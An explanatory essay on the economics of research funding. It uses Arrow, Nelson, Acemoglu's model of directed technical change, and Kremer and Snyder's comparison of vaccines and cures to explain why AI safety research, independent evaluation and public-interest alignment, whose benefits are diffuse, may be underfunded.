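# Concentrated and diffuse benefits and the funding of AI safety research

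## What makes the benefits of research concentrated or diffuse?

Research produces knowledge, and the people who gain from that knowledge are often not the people who paid for it. Economists of innovation study what follows from this for the amount of research a society does, and also for the direction of innovation, meaning how research effort divides between possible uses. Both questions now bear on artificial intelligence. The companies that train general-purpose AI models (developers, for short), along with donors and governments, decide how much to spend on three kinds of work:

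- safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm by accident, misuse or loss of control;
- independent evaluation, the testing of AI systems by a body the developer does not control;
- public-interest alignment, work to make AI systems serve the people they affect and not only the developer or the paying user.

A benefit is concentrated when a few parties each have a large stake in it, and diffuse when many parties each have a small stake. A new alloy that saves one aircraft maker $50m a year has a concentrated benefit. Cleaner air worth $5 a year to each of ten million people has a diffuse benefit of the same total size. The number of people who benefit is distinct from the share of the value that the payer can capture and from whether the beneficiaries have organised. The natural expectation that research money will go to the alloy conflates these three factors.

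### Numbers, capture and organisation

Whether the benefits of research are concentrated or diffuse depends very little on how many people benefit. A better phone helps millions of people a little each, and companies spend heavily on developing one because every buyer pays for it. The same is true of language models, which *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) classes as "quasi-public goods" because one model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per user, yet its owner can exclude anyone who does not pay.

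What the phone maker has is appropriability, the share of an innovation's total value that whoever pays for it can capture. Weather forecasts and medicines both help enormous numbers of people, but they differ sharply in this respect. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research of work by the economist William Nordhaus, uses them as opposite cases. Forecasting knowledge is in the public domain, so its gains pass to users. Drug companies have well-defined products and strong patents, and may keep a large fraction of the gains. (Capture varies within medicine too: a vaccine can earn less than a treatment of equal value.)

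Having few beneficiaries does not guarantee that whoever does the research can capture its value either. Suppose a laboratory publishes a cheap fix for a fault that affects five companies. Each company stands to gain a lot from the fix, but can use it without paying the laboratory.

Even when nobody can charge the beneficiaries of research individually, they may still fund it together through trade association dues, charitable donations or taxes. Organising is usually easier for a few parties with large stakes than for millions with small ones, which is one reason patients with a rare disease can sometimes win research money that a much larger public cannot.

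Costs can also be concentrated or diffuse. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, looks at preparation for AI emergencies, such as response plans that companies and governments agree in advance. Many parties would gain some resilience, but the cost falls on those who must slow development, limit what they deploy or pay for standby capacity. Mengesha predicts resistance to any measure that imposes real constraints, as well as free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

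### Public goods, externalities and spillovers

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily be excluded. Goods can have one of these properties without the other. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, set out the combinations with international examples:

| | Owners can exclude others | Nobody can easily exclude others |
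|---|---|---|
| **One party's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **One party's use leaves just as much** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A phone is a private good, and a language model behind a paywall is close to a club good. Safety research is harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues note that when one project uses inputs such as computing power, money and skilled people, less is left for others. The knowledge it produces often behaves like a public good, because methods for making models more robust tend to spread through the field even when a company restricts them for a time. But some safety techniques also make models more capable, and a state or company may keep those to itself.

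A clearer case is the public benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. One group can use a benchmark without stopping others from using it, and regulators, corporate buyers and the general public all gain from reliable scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that private incentives will undersupply such tests. The problem gets worse as models improve, because valid measurement becomes more important and also costs more, since test makers have to keep writing harder tasks.

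An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. When a factory's smoke drifts over a town, the town bears a cost that neither the factory nor its customers pay. Research has a beneficial externality called a spillover, which is knowledge from one party's research that others use without paying. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes product and process improvements spreading to other firms in this way, which raises the return to society but not to the inventing firm.

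AI safety research may benefit two groups of outsiders. Rival developers may pick up a safety method through spillovers, and members of the public may escape a harm without ever knowing that the method exists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the free riding that arises among rivals. A company benefits when its competitors improve their security, but would rather not pay to improve its own. Five companies could in principle agree to split the cost, but it would be much harder to bring the public into such an agreement.

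### Why markets underfund research

The standard argument is that firms invest less in research than is best for society, which justifies government support. It dates from around 1960 and comes from two economists connected with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, credits the argument to Richard Nelson's 1959 paper "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". Nelson wrote in the abstract of a later essay that the range of inventions basic research may help is unpredictable but often large. A company in one line of business can use only some of those inventions.

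Kenneth Arrow gave the argument its general form in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). The paper treats invention as the production of information and gives three reasons why a competitive market will produce too little of it.

The first is risk. Nobody can predict the result of research from what goes into it, and firms tend to avoid risky projects. Insurance would normally help, but a company insured against failure would have less reason to succeed. A large corporation can run many small projects and offset its failures with its successes, though Arrow thought this an imperfect substitute for insurance.

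Appropriability is also limited, meaning that discoverers cannot collect payment from everyone who benefits from their work. Arrow imagines elaborate tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose ought to pay for the discovery. So should another inventor who hears of the result and tests chemically similar metals, and so should anyone who profits from what that inventor finds. No patent system could track all these uses. Selling the information directly is also difficult, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to buy it.

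The last reason is what Arrow calls increasing returns in use. A discovery costs the same to make whether one factory uses it or a thousand do. Once it exists, the best price for society is the cost of passing it on, which is often close to zero, and at that price the discoverer earns nothing. At any higher price, the discoverer earns money but some users go without the discovery. This drawback of stronger property rights could be serious for safety research, because some rivals may go without a safety method if they must buy a licence for it.

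Arrow also found a bias against big inventions. If a competitive industry makes something for $50 a unit and an inventor cuts the cost to $40, the inventor can charge a royalty of $10 a unit. The price stays at $50, and the inventor gets the whole gain. If the invention cuts the cost far enough, however, the most profitable royalty leaves the price below $50, because the extra sales earn the inventor more than a higher royalty would. Buyers then get part of the gain, and the inventor's share falls.

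Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, which is used only as an input to more research. He proposed that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, fund the work.

The biochemist Terence Kealey disputes this, arguing that industry and private philanthropy would support the science society needs, and do so more efficiently than the state. Nelson attacks this view in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public subsidy but finds that the empirical evidence still favours the presumption that research is underfunded.

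Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still held that open publication of basic findings is best for progress, but no longer thought "market failure" a good explanation of why universities do research. Universities and scientific communities have their own traditions and purposes, and were not created to correct a market failure. For AI safety, the argument from 1959 and 1962 implies that profit alone will leave a gap, but it does not show how much of that gap other institutions already fill.

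### How much innovators keep

In 2004 Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, according to the NBER summary. By his estimate, innovators get about 7% of the surplus in the first year, and their extra profits then shrink by 20% a year as patents expire, competitors imitate them or better products arrive. At that rate their share is below 1% after ten years, while users go on benefiting.

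Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate counts only profits above the normal return on investment, so a firm can recover its costs and earn an ordinary profit yet appear to have captured almost none of the value. The estimate is also an average over industries as different as forecasting and pharmaceuticals. *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation*, a University of Hawaii textbook chapter, reports studies with far higher estimates, in which the original inventor receives between a third and a half of the economic benefits. On all of these estimates, at least half of the value goes to others, but the size of the incentive problem is much less certain than it would seem from the 2.2% alone.

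Companies do a lot of research even when they keep only a low share of its value. *R&D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that private firms spend $463bn a year on research and development, against $138bn from the public sector. It cites an estimate by the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers that each dollar of research creates $14 of value on average. If that is right, a company need keep only about 7 cents of each dollar of value to get its money back. Plenty of research meets that threshold. Research that falls short can be just as valuable to society, but whoever pays for it keeps too small a share of the value.

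### An invented example

Suppose a new safety method costs $80m to develop. It is worth $20m to the developer that makes it, perhaps through fewer costly failures. It is worth $10m to each of four rivals, who can copy it, and $2bn to the public, who suffer less harm.

| Party | Value of the method |
|---|---|
| The developer that makes it | $20m |
| Four rivals, $10m each | $40m |
| The public | $2,000m |
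| **Total** | **$2,060m** |
| **Cost** | **$80m** |

Society gains $1,980m if somebody develops the method, but a developer that does so alone loses $60m, so none will. Even if all five developers pooled their money, with perfect trust and no free riding, the method would be worth $60m to them together and they would still lose $20m. A patent would not help, because the developer could recover at most $40m of its $60m loss from its rivals.

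Let V be the total value of the research, C its cost and α its appropriability, the share of V that whoever pays for it captures. Society should want the research whenever V is greater than C, but a company that looks only at its own return will pay for it only when αV is greater than C. Here α is 20/2,060, or just under 1%, for the developer acting alone, and 60/2,060, or about 3%, for all five together. They would have to capture almost 4% of V to cover the cost.

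Who would fund the method depends on its cost. If it cost $15m, the developer would pay for it alone and everyone else would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for cases like this, where one party's own stake is large enough for it to provide a public good unaided. At $50m, the five developers would gain by sharing the cost, and the obstacle would be free riding among them. Above $60m, no agreement between developers would be enough, and some of the money would have to come from outside.

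The outside contribution does not have to be large. If the public in the example is 200 million people, the method is worth $10 to each of them, and 10 cents from each would cover the missing $20m. But nobody will go to much trouble over a $10 benefit, and each person can get the benefit without paying the 10 cents.

### The thesis in two parts

The claim that concentrated benefits draw too much research money, at the expense of AI safety, contains two claims, and evidence can support or weaken each one separately.

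1. **Research leans towards capturable value.** Among projects with the same cost and the same value to society, more money goes to those whose payers can capture more of that value.
2. **Safety work with diffuse benefits is therefore underfunded.** Some safety research, independent evaluation and public-interest alignment would be worth more to society than it costs, and goes without money because no payer can capture enough of the value.

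Economists had early evidence that research spending leans towards work whose value someone can capture. In *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of the research at the time, Nelson (1959) found that perceived profit opportunities strongly motivate invention and help to explain why technology advances faster in some fields than in others. Evidence that research spending follows social value about equally well whether or not anyone can charge for the results would count against the claim that spending leans this way.

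Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies underprovide safety research because it has large upfront costs and considerable spillovers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the argument is mostly theoretical. It could fail in practice if safety is worth much more to a developer than the $20m in the example, either because customers pay for reliable models or because one bad accident could ruin the company. It could also fail if donors and governments are already supplying the missing money.

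## How do profits steer research towards some uses and away from others?

The claim that research leans towards capturable value concerns the direction of research. A country could spend the right total on research and still get too much of one technology and too little of another. For example, antibiotics and dietary supplements both came out of research, but in the 2010s Americans spent about $10bn a year on antibiotics and more than $30bn on supplements, which lack good evidence of any benefit. In *Distorted Innovation*, a lecture to the American Economic Association, Acemoglu (2023) uses this comparison to ask whether markets develop the right technologies.

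Economists call this subject directed technical change. John Hicks raised it in 1932, arguing that a high price for an input leads inventors to look for ways to use less of it. Theories in the 1960s assumed a rule for how technology would develop, and their conclusions depended heavily on that rule. Since 1998, economists have instead modelled inventors who choose between fields for profit.

### A model with two sectors

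Acemoglu's model has two sectors, which can stand for clean and dirty cars, or for preventing and curing disease. Each sector makes its product with labour and a range of specialised "machines", which could be drugs or engine designs. A sector with more kinds of machine has more advanced technology. A fixed number of scientists invent new kinds of machine. Each scientist picks a sector, and whoever invents a machine earns the profit from selling it.

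A scientist choosing a sector compares what a new machine would earn with how easy it would be to invent. Earnings rise with the size of the market, meaning how much customers spend on the sector's product. They also rise with the markup, meaning how far a machine's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. Rival firms can copy each machine, though less efficiently, which limits the markup.

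How easy something is to invent depends partly on past work. After decades of research on petrol engines, the next improvement to a petrol engine may come more easily than an equal improvement to an electric motor. Economists call this path dependence.

Prices have the opposite effect, because as a sector's technology improves, it produces more, its product gets cheaper and further inventions earn less. Research goes to the larger market if two sectors' products can replace each other, but if they cannot, a shortage of one makes it expensive enough to attract research. After the Dust Bowl of the 1930s eroded the soil of the American Midwest, agricultural innovation shifted towards the crops that had suffered most, according to work by Jacob Moscona that Acemoglu describes.

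Usually the price effect keeps some scientists in each sector. But if path dependence is strong enough to overcome it, all the scientists end up in one sector and the other stops advancing.

### Evidence that research follows sales

The model's simplest prediction is that larger markets attract more research. Comparing sales with innovation cannot test this, because a good new drug also increases sales. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the American population. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, then calculated how much each market would have grown or shrunk from changes in population and income alone. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs for young people shrank and the market for drugs for middle-aged people grew.

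A 1% increase in the size of the potential market led to about 6% more new drugs of all kinds, or about 4% more excluding generics. The number of new drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market rose by 4 to 6%.

These figures are more plausible than they look because actual sales grew by about 4% for each 1% of growth in the potential market, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual sales. Acemoglu and Linn also found signs that companies plan for demographic change 10 to 20 years ahead. They warn that the additional drugs may be less useful than the average one, so medical progress may have increased by less than the number of drugs.

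*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* finds a weaker response. It estimates that a 1% larger market brings well under 0.5% more new drugs, and that one more new drug requires about $1.8bn of additional revenue over the life of a patent. Both studies find that research increases with sales, but their estimates of how much differ by a factor of two or more.

The pattern also appears outside medicine. During the American Civil War, the Union navy cut off the southern cotton that British mills relied on. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. Walker Hanlon found that patents for spinning machinery then rose sharply, but patents for weaving and for industries outside textiles did not.

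Energy prices have similar effects. Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins studied air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogues from 1957 to 1993. The models on sale became more energy-efficient when energy prices rose, but the overall pace of technical change did not change significantly. This suggests that prices can change the direction of research more than the total amount.

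Research responds much less to need than to sales. Acemoglu uses data on medical articles about 279 diseases in 193 countries from 1990 to 2019. When a disease's burden in a country rises by 1%, measured in healthy years of life lost, research on that disease there rises by only 0.11 to 0.14% in the long run. These figures are only loosely comparable with those for new drugs, because medical articles include a lot of work that companies did not pay for.

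Acemoglu and three co-authors found that global medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Crop research has the same bias. Moscona and Sastry found that new crop varieties resist the pests of the United States and other Western countries, while farmers elsewhere face different ones. They estimate that targeting research better to poorer countries' conditions could raise world agricultural output by about 58%. In both cases, the people who miss out are numerous and have a lot to gain, but they have little money to spend.

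### Why the market's division differs from the best one

Following sales is not always a mistake, since people often spend most on what they value most. The model shows when it becomes one.

Call the sectors 1 and 2. Let N₁ and N₂ be the number of kinds of machine in each, and S₁ and S₂ the amount customers spend on each sector's product. Let m₁ and m₂ be the share of a machine's price that is profit in each sector. If a machine costs $40 to make and sells for $100, m is 0.6.

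The machines in a sector share its customers' spending, so a new machine earns its inventor a profit proportional to m × S/N. The number of machines a scientist can invent is proportional to N^δ, where δ measures path dependence. At δ = 0, past inventions give no head start. (The full model also lets one field be harder than the other, but this affects the market and the ideal in the same way.) Scientists move to the better-paid sector until the two rewards are equal:

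m₁ × (S₁/N₁) × N₁^δ = m₂ × (S₂/N₂) × N₂^δ

Now imagine a planner who assigns the scientists and wants the best result for society. A new machine adds to national output in proportion to S/N, whatever its markup, so the planner has no reason to care about m. But the planner does care about externalities. Let τ be the harm a machine does to outsiders as a share of its value, so that a machine that benefits outsiders has a negative τ. The best division satisfies:

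(1 − τ₁) × (S₁/N₁) × N₁^δ = (1 − τ₂) × (S₂/N₂) × N₂^δ

The two conditions are the same except that the market has m where the planner has 1 − τ. Differences between the sectors in markups or externalities therefore distort the direction of research, but low profits alone do not. If m is 5% in both sectors and neither affects outsiders, the market divides its scientists correctly between them, even if society has too few scientists.

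Let n be N₂/N₁, the technology of sector 2 relative to sector 1. Spending also shifts as n changes, by an amount that depends on σ, a measure of how easily one sector's technology can replace the other's. Solving both conditions for n and dividing one by the other gives:

best n ÷ market n = [(m₁/m₂) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

A result of 1 means the market gets the direction right, and a result of 0.5 means n should be half what it is. The exponent grows with both σ and δ, so a small difference in markups or externalities can cause a large distortion when the technologies are close substitutes and past work gives a head start. The formula applies only while δσ is below 1, because above that level all scientists end up in one sector.

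The planner in this model can move scientists but cannot cap prices or tax pollution. Acemoglu restricts the planner this way because governments often lack the information or political support to set such taxes, and because a pollution tax alone does not fully correct the direction of research in models of this kind. High markups also mean that fewer people use the product. Society would benefit from more output of a high-markup product, but in the model this matters less than the excess of scientists the markup attracts.

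Acemoglu does not apply the formula to AI safety, but it would imply that the market assigns no scientists to a safety method that nobody pays for, however much it helps outsiders, because its m is zero. If a developer can charge more for a safer model, m is above zero, and the division of scientists between safety and other improvements depends on how their margins compare. It also depends on σ. If customers will not buy a capable model unless it is also safe, the two kinds of research are poor substitutes, and a given difference in margins would distort the division less.

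### Estimates for medicine, cars and automation

To use the formula, Acemoglu needed markups, externalities, and values for δ and σ. He took the markups and externalities from company accounts and earlier research. He estimated δ and σ from data on patents and medical articles, by measuring how new work in a field responds to the stock of past work and to an outside change, such as a rise in fuel prices. The table gives the results, with ranges from the *Online Appendices* for other versions of the estimates.

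| | Medicine | Cars | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology the market favours** | Cures | Combustion engines | Automation |
| **Alternative** | Prevention | Electric and hybrid vehicles | Other technology |
| **Source of the distortion** | Higher markups on cures | Carbon damage within the US | Wages that displaced workers lose |
| **Existing patents, favoured technology per alternative** | 16.2 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
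| **Best ratio as a fraction of the market's** | 0.43–0.45 | 0.44–0.57 | 0.79–0.82 |
| **Range in other versions** | 0.11–0.45 | 0.37–0.74 | 0.34–0.83 |
| **Welfare cost** | 5–6% of health consumption | 2–3% of consumption | About 1% of consumption |

Acemoglu estimated markups in medicine from the 1980–2016 accounts of listed American companies. The price of a typical curative product was 170% above the cost of making one more unit, against 46% for a preventive one. Profit therefore made up 63% of the price of a cure and 32% of the price of a preventive, so m₁/m₂ is about 0.5. With an exponent of about 1.2, the formula gives 0.44 (Acemoglu reports 0.43, from unrounded figures). The world has about 16 curative patents for every preventive one, and on this estimate the best ratio would be about 7 to 1.

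Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder, among others, have studied why sellers can charge so much more for cures. As a check that does not use markups, Acemoglu compared the health gains from 71 technologies and found that a dollar spent on prevention bought about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on cures. Treating this gap as an externality gives a ratio closer to 1, at 0.58 to 0.59, but a much larger welfare loss of 17 to 18%.

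For the medical estimate, Acemoglu had no detailed data that separated preventive from curative research, so he estimated δ and σ from shifts of research between diseases. Scientists may not move between prevention and cure in the same way. His preventive group combines vaccine makers and diagnostics companies with basic health providers, whose thin margins may explain part of the difference in markups. The ratio also varies with the statistical method. Most versions in the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* give about 0.4, but a few go as low as 0.11.

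For cars, Acemoglu reused data that Philippe Aghion and four co-authors had compiled on the patents of 3,412 firms in 58 countries from 1986 to 2005. Car companies sell in different countries, so a fuel tax in one country affects some more than others. Aghion and his co-authors had found that higher fuel prices lead companies to patent more clean technology and less dirty technology, and that companies tend to keep working on whatever they worked on before. Acemoglu estimates that a 1% rise in fuel prices lowers the ratio of dirty to clean technology by 1.2 to 1.9% in the long run. The ratio of 0.57 is also based on the lower figure, which is statistically weak.

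A small externality can cause a large distortion, as it does with cars. Acemoglu put the harm from carbon emissions at 13% of the value of the dirty technology. But clean and dirty cars are close substitutes, so the exponent is between 4 and 6. The best ratio of dirty to clean technology is therefore about half the market's ratio.

That 13% includes only damage within the United States, which is about $26 of the $185 that each tonne of emissions costs the world. With global damage included, the harm rises to 94% of the technology's value and the best amount of dirty research falls almost to zero. Most of the benefit of clean technology goes to people in other countries, so a government that counts only benefits to its own citizens will leave most of it out.

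The estimate for automation is based on how ageing workforces affected patenting in 66 countries. The externality in this case is the income workers lose when machines replace them, and the distortion is smaller.

Acemoglu calls all these results suggestive, meant to stimulate more work, and asks readers to treat them with "ample caution" because the markups and externalities are even less certain than the other numbers. The evidence on markups is especially thin. He assumed equal markups for cars and automation, and he knew of only one study on how markups affect the direction of research, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams's comparison of cancer trials. It is well established that research responds to market size and prices, but the exact size of the distortion remains uncertain.

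### Crowding into the best problems

Research can go in the wrong direction even when inventors capture all the value of their work. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, assume that a solution is worth exactly as much to whoever finds it as to society, and still conclude that too many researchers work on the most rewarding problems.

Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in any period. Two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Each is equally likely to win the prize.

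With only one period, society does equally well whether they both choose the valuable problem or split up. The expected value is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 in the first case and 3/8 × (3 + 1) = 1.5 in the second.

With two periods, the total expected value to society is slightly higher if the two researchers start on different problems (2.55) than if both start on the valuable one (2.50). If the valuable problem remains unsolved, both can work on it in the second period. Each researcher still prefers to start on the valuable problem, because one who leaves it for later has to share the benefit of waiting with the other. If the other is already working on it, joining in is worth 1.25, while taking the lesser problem is worth only 0.90.

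The loss in this example is tiny, but it grows with more researchers and more problems. In a version where researchers stay on the problem they first choose, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best division of researchers could be worth up to about 20% more than the market's. They think losses could be far greater when researchers move from one problem to the next and each move is costly, because whenever somebody solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it must bear the cost of moving. These calculations illustrate the theory and do not measure any real industry. In the theory, the market divides researchers correctly if they can change problems at no cost and never duplicate each other's work.

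Patents do not solve this problem because they give rights over solutions, while the unsolved problems still have no owner. An owner would limit how many researchers worked on each one. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing less profitable lines of research, perhaps with a levy on patent profits.

Their result complicates the claim that money goes to research whose benefits are easy to charge for. A field may instead be crowded because its problems are valuable or easy to solve. Research funded by universities or donors may also be crowded, since academic fields have fashionable topics too. Uneven spending is therefore weak evidence of a bias towards concentrated benefits, unless the projects being compared are similar in difficulty and value to society.

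### Objections to steering research

Acemoglu accepts as valid the objection that even if markets choose badly, governments may choose worse. Many past attempts to pick winning industries have failed, and he cites a study in which Chinese subsidies did not make companies more productive. He thinks companies and scientists are better than officials at trying out new methods.

He replies that correcting a measurable distortion takes less judgement than picking a winning technology. A government can know that carbon emissions do harm without knowing which battery will succeed. For this reason he estimates only the effects of markups and externalities, although he believes three other things also distort research: fashions among researchers, effects on inequality, and failures to coordinate on a better technology. AI is his main example of a fashion. He argues that the ambition to match human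 performance leads researchers to work too much on automation and too little on tools that help people do their jobs.

This reply is more convincing for carbon, where economists have detailed estimates of the damage, than for AI safety. To decide how much a safety method is worth to the public, officials would have to estimate the likelihood of accidents that may never have happened before and the damage they would do, which requires some of the judgement that Acemoglu hopes to spare them.

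A second objection is that the direction of research matters less than the total amount. If society does far too little research of every kind, a general subsidy might do more good than moving scientists between fields, and would involve less interference. Acemoglu replies that this is an empirical question, and offers his three sets of estimates as evidence that direction matters. But his model keeps the number of scientists fixed, so it can't be used to compare the loss from misdirected research with the loss from too little research. A loss of 5 to 6% of health consumption is large, but the loss from too little medical research could be larger.

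The total amount of research and its direction are also harder to separate in practice than in the model. A general subsidy such as a tax credit lets companies choose their projects, so it will mostly expand the research they already find profitable. In the invented example of the $80m safety method, a developer acting alone would still lose $40m if a subsidy covered a quarter of the cost.

Acemoglu answers the objection about lobbying less fully than any other. He grants that corruption and political problems spoiled much industrial policy in the past, and that interest groups have often tried to block new technology to protect their profits. The same problems could undermine a programme to redirect research. He says only that the ability to change technology's direction may open up new political possibilities, which he leaves for future work. The difficulty is greatest where benefits are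 diffuse, because the people who would gain from a new direction are harder to organise than the companies that gain from the present one.

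## Why can a cure earn more than a prevention of equal value?

A vaccine and a cure for the same disease can save people from the same amount of harm, but many observers of the drug industry believe that companies earn less from the vaccine. A common explanation is that patients take a drug every day and a vaccine only once or twice. However, an article on the economics website VoxEU points out that a rational buyer should be willing to pay as much upfront for a vaccine as they would pay over time for equally useful pills. *Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) offers a different explanation, based on when people buy. People buy a vaccine before they know whether they will fall ill, so its value is spread over everyone at risk. They buy a cure afterwards, so its value is concentrated among the few who are ill. Because the disease and the total harm are the same, this is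 a useful comparison of diffuse and concentrated benefits.

### One disease, two products

Suppose a disease does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it. A single company can develop a vaccine or a cure. Either would work perfectly and cost nothing to make, and people will pay up to the harm they expect to avoid. The company knows how risk varies across the population but not any one person's risk, so it charges everyone the same price.

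| | 100 people at 19% risk | 90 people at 10% risk, 10 at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| **Vaccine** | $19 × 100 = $1,900 | $10 × 100 or $100 × 10 = $1,000 |
| **Cure** | $100 × 19 = $1,900 | $100 × 19 = $1,900 |

In both populations 19 people can expect to fall ill, and each will pay $100 for a cure. When everyone has the same risk, the vaccine earns just as much as the cure. When risks differ, it earns $900 less, whichever of two prices the company charges. At $10, the ten people at high risk pay $10 for something worth $100 to them. At $100, the other 90 people don't buy it. The cure still earns the full amount because everyone who is ill values it at $100, whatever their risk was beforehand.

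The vaccine in the first population has a diffuse benefit that is easy to charge for, as a better phone does. The seller can capture a smaller share of the value only when people's stakes differ and the seller cannot tell whose are large.

The difference in earnings can lead the company to make the wrong choice. Suppose the cure would cost $1,890 to develop and the vaccine $1,010. The company develops the cure, although the vaccine would do the same good for $880 less. If the cure would instead cost $1,910, the company develops neither, and society goes without a vaccine worth $890 more than its cost. In this basic model, the company develops a vaccine only when that is also best for society.

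### Why a Zipf spread of risk is the worst case

The vaccine in the example earns $1,000 at either price because of how the risks are spread. Going from the low-risk group to the high-risk group multiplies the risk by ten and divides the number of people with at least that risk by ten. Statisticians call this pattern a Zipf distribution, a kind of power law.

Kremer and Snyder extend the pattern by adding 900 people with a 1% risk and 9,000 with a 0.1% risk. Each new group adds $900 to the cure's revenue, bringing it to $3,700. The vaccine still earns $1,000, whether the company charges $100, $10, $1 or 10 cents. The vaccine's revenue therefore falls from 53% of the cure's to 27%, and that share approaches zero as more such groups are added.

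The worst spread of risk for the vaccine is one in which every price earns the same revenue. If one price earned more than all the others, moving a little risk from the people who would only just buy at that price to other people would lower the company's best revenue without changing the total amount of disease, so that spread could not be the worst. No such change is possible when every price earns the same.

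A simple measure of how much risk varies, such as its variance, does not predict the vaccine's earnings. Kremer and Snyder prove that a change that increases the variance can raise or lower those earnings. The number of risk levels does limit how far the vaccine's earnings can fall below the cure's. With two levels, the vaccine always earns at least half as much as the cure, and with five levels, at least a fifth.

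The other influence is how common the disease is. Let R be the vaccine's revenue as a share of the cure's, and μ the share of the population that would catch the disease. Let r be the lowest value R can take at that μ. Let Z measure how closely the spread of risk resembles the worst case, from 0 when everyone at risk has the same risk to 1 for a full Zipf distribution. Then:

R = 1 − Z × (1 − r), where r solves r × [1 − ln(μ × r)] = 1

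| Share of people who would catch the disease (μ) | Lowest possible vaccine revenue, as a share of the cure's (r) |
|---|---|
| 74% | 50% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 1.3% | 14% |

If three quarters of people would catch a disease, most people must be at high risk, so their risks cannot differ very much. If a disease is rare, a few people can be at high risk while a great many others are at almost none.

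### Estimates for real diseases

To apply the formula, Kremer and Snyder needed the whole distribution of risk, not just its average. For sexually transmitted infections, they used a 2010 American health survey in which 4,479 people reported their number of sexual partners. The average was 12.7, but a few reported as many as 1,000. For heart attacks, they put survey data on age, smoking, cholesterol and other factors into a standard model of ten-year risk.

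| Preventive's revenue as a share of the treatment's | Counting differences in risk | Also counting differences in income |
|---|---|---|
| **HIV, same infection risk per partner** | 26% | 40% |
| **HIV, infection risk varies by group** | 27% | 38% |
| **HPV (human papillomavirus)** | 55% | 80% |
| **Heart attack** | 43% | 62% |

HIV is rare in the United States, and its risk is close to a Zipf distribution. In the simplest version, Z is 0.853 and r is 0.136, which gives an R of 0.263. At the most profitable price, 17% of people would buy the vaccine. When Kremer and Snyder let infection rates vary by sex, race and sexual orientation, the best strategy became charging a much higher price to a tiny group at the highest risk, but R hardly changed. HPV is far more common, so its vaccine does better.

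Adjusting for income narrows the gap because people at higher risk of HIV tend to be slightly poorer, which makes willingness to pay for a vaccine less uneven. The adjustment assumes that health spending rises by 0.4% for each 1% rise in income, an estimate from 1953, when most Americans had no health insurance. Income makes little difference to what insured people spend today, so the lower figures would apply to them.

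These are calculations of what a monopolist could earn from well-informed individuals, and companies' actual revenues may be quite different. The HIV figure has also changed between versions of the work. *When Is Prevention More Profitable than Cure?* (Kremer and Snyder, 2013) put the vaccine's revenue at half the drug's.

### The test on vaccine development

The theory predicts that companies will develop fewer vaccines for diseases whose risk falls mainly on a distinct group. Kremer and Snyder tested this on 58 infectious diseases from the American list of notifiable diseases. They counted a disease's risk as uneven if the disease spreads through sex or contact with animals, occurs only in certain habitats, or mainly affects a group such as hospital patients or soldiers.

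Vaccines existed for about 56% of the diseases with more even risk and 16% of those with uneven risk, a gap of 41 percentage points. For drugs the figures were 78% and 73%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with drugs matters because diseases of small groups may be poor markets, which should discourage drugs as well as vaccines. After adjustment for the type of organism, the number of cases in 1944 and whether the disease begins in childhood, the gap for vaccines was still 37 points, 33 more than the gap for drugs.

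This evidence is only suggestive. The sample is small, and a yes-or-no judgement about each disease stands in for Z. The difference between vaccines and drugs shrinks when the bacterial diseases are excluded, and is no longer statistically significant when the sexually transmitted infections are. Kremer and Snyder had no data on government subsidies and could adjust only roughly for scientific difficulty. If vaccines against sexually transmitted infections are unusually hard to make, pricing doesn't explain all of the gap. The results also give little support to the prediction about rarity, perhaps because nearly all the diseases on the list are rare.

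### When prevention earns more

The bias can reverse if people learn something after falling ill that they could not have known before. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of a disease. Of the 100 who catch it, 90 suffer $10 of harm and 10 suffer $100, and nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. Each person's expected loss is $1.90, so a vaccine earns $1,900. A company selling a cure can charge 100 patients $10 or 10 patients $100, and earns $1,000 either way.

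Polio may be a real case. Only about 5% of infections cause symptoms, and about a tenth of those cause severe nerve damage. When Kremer and Snyder wrote, polio had had vaccines for decades but no good drug treatment. They note, however, that scientific difficulty could explain this just as well.

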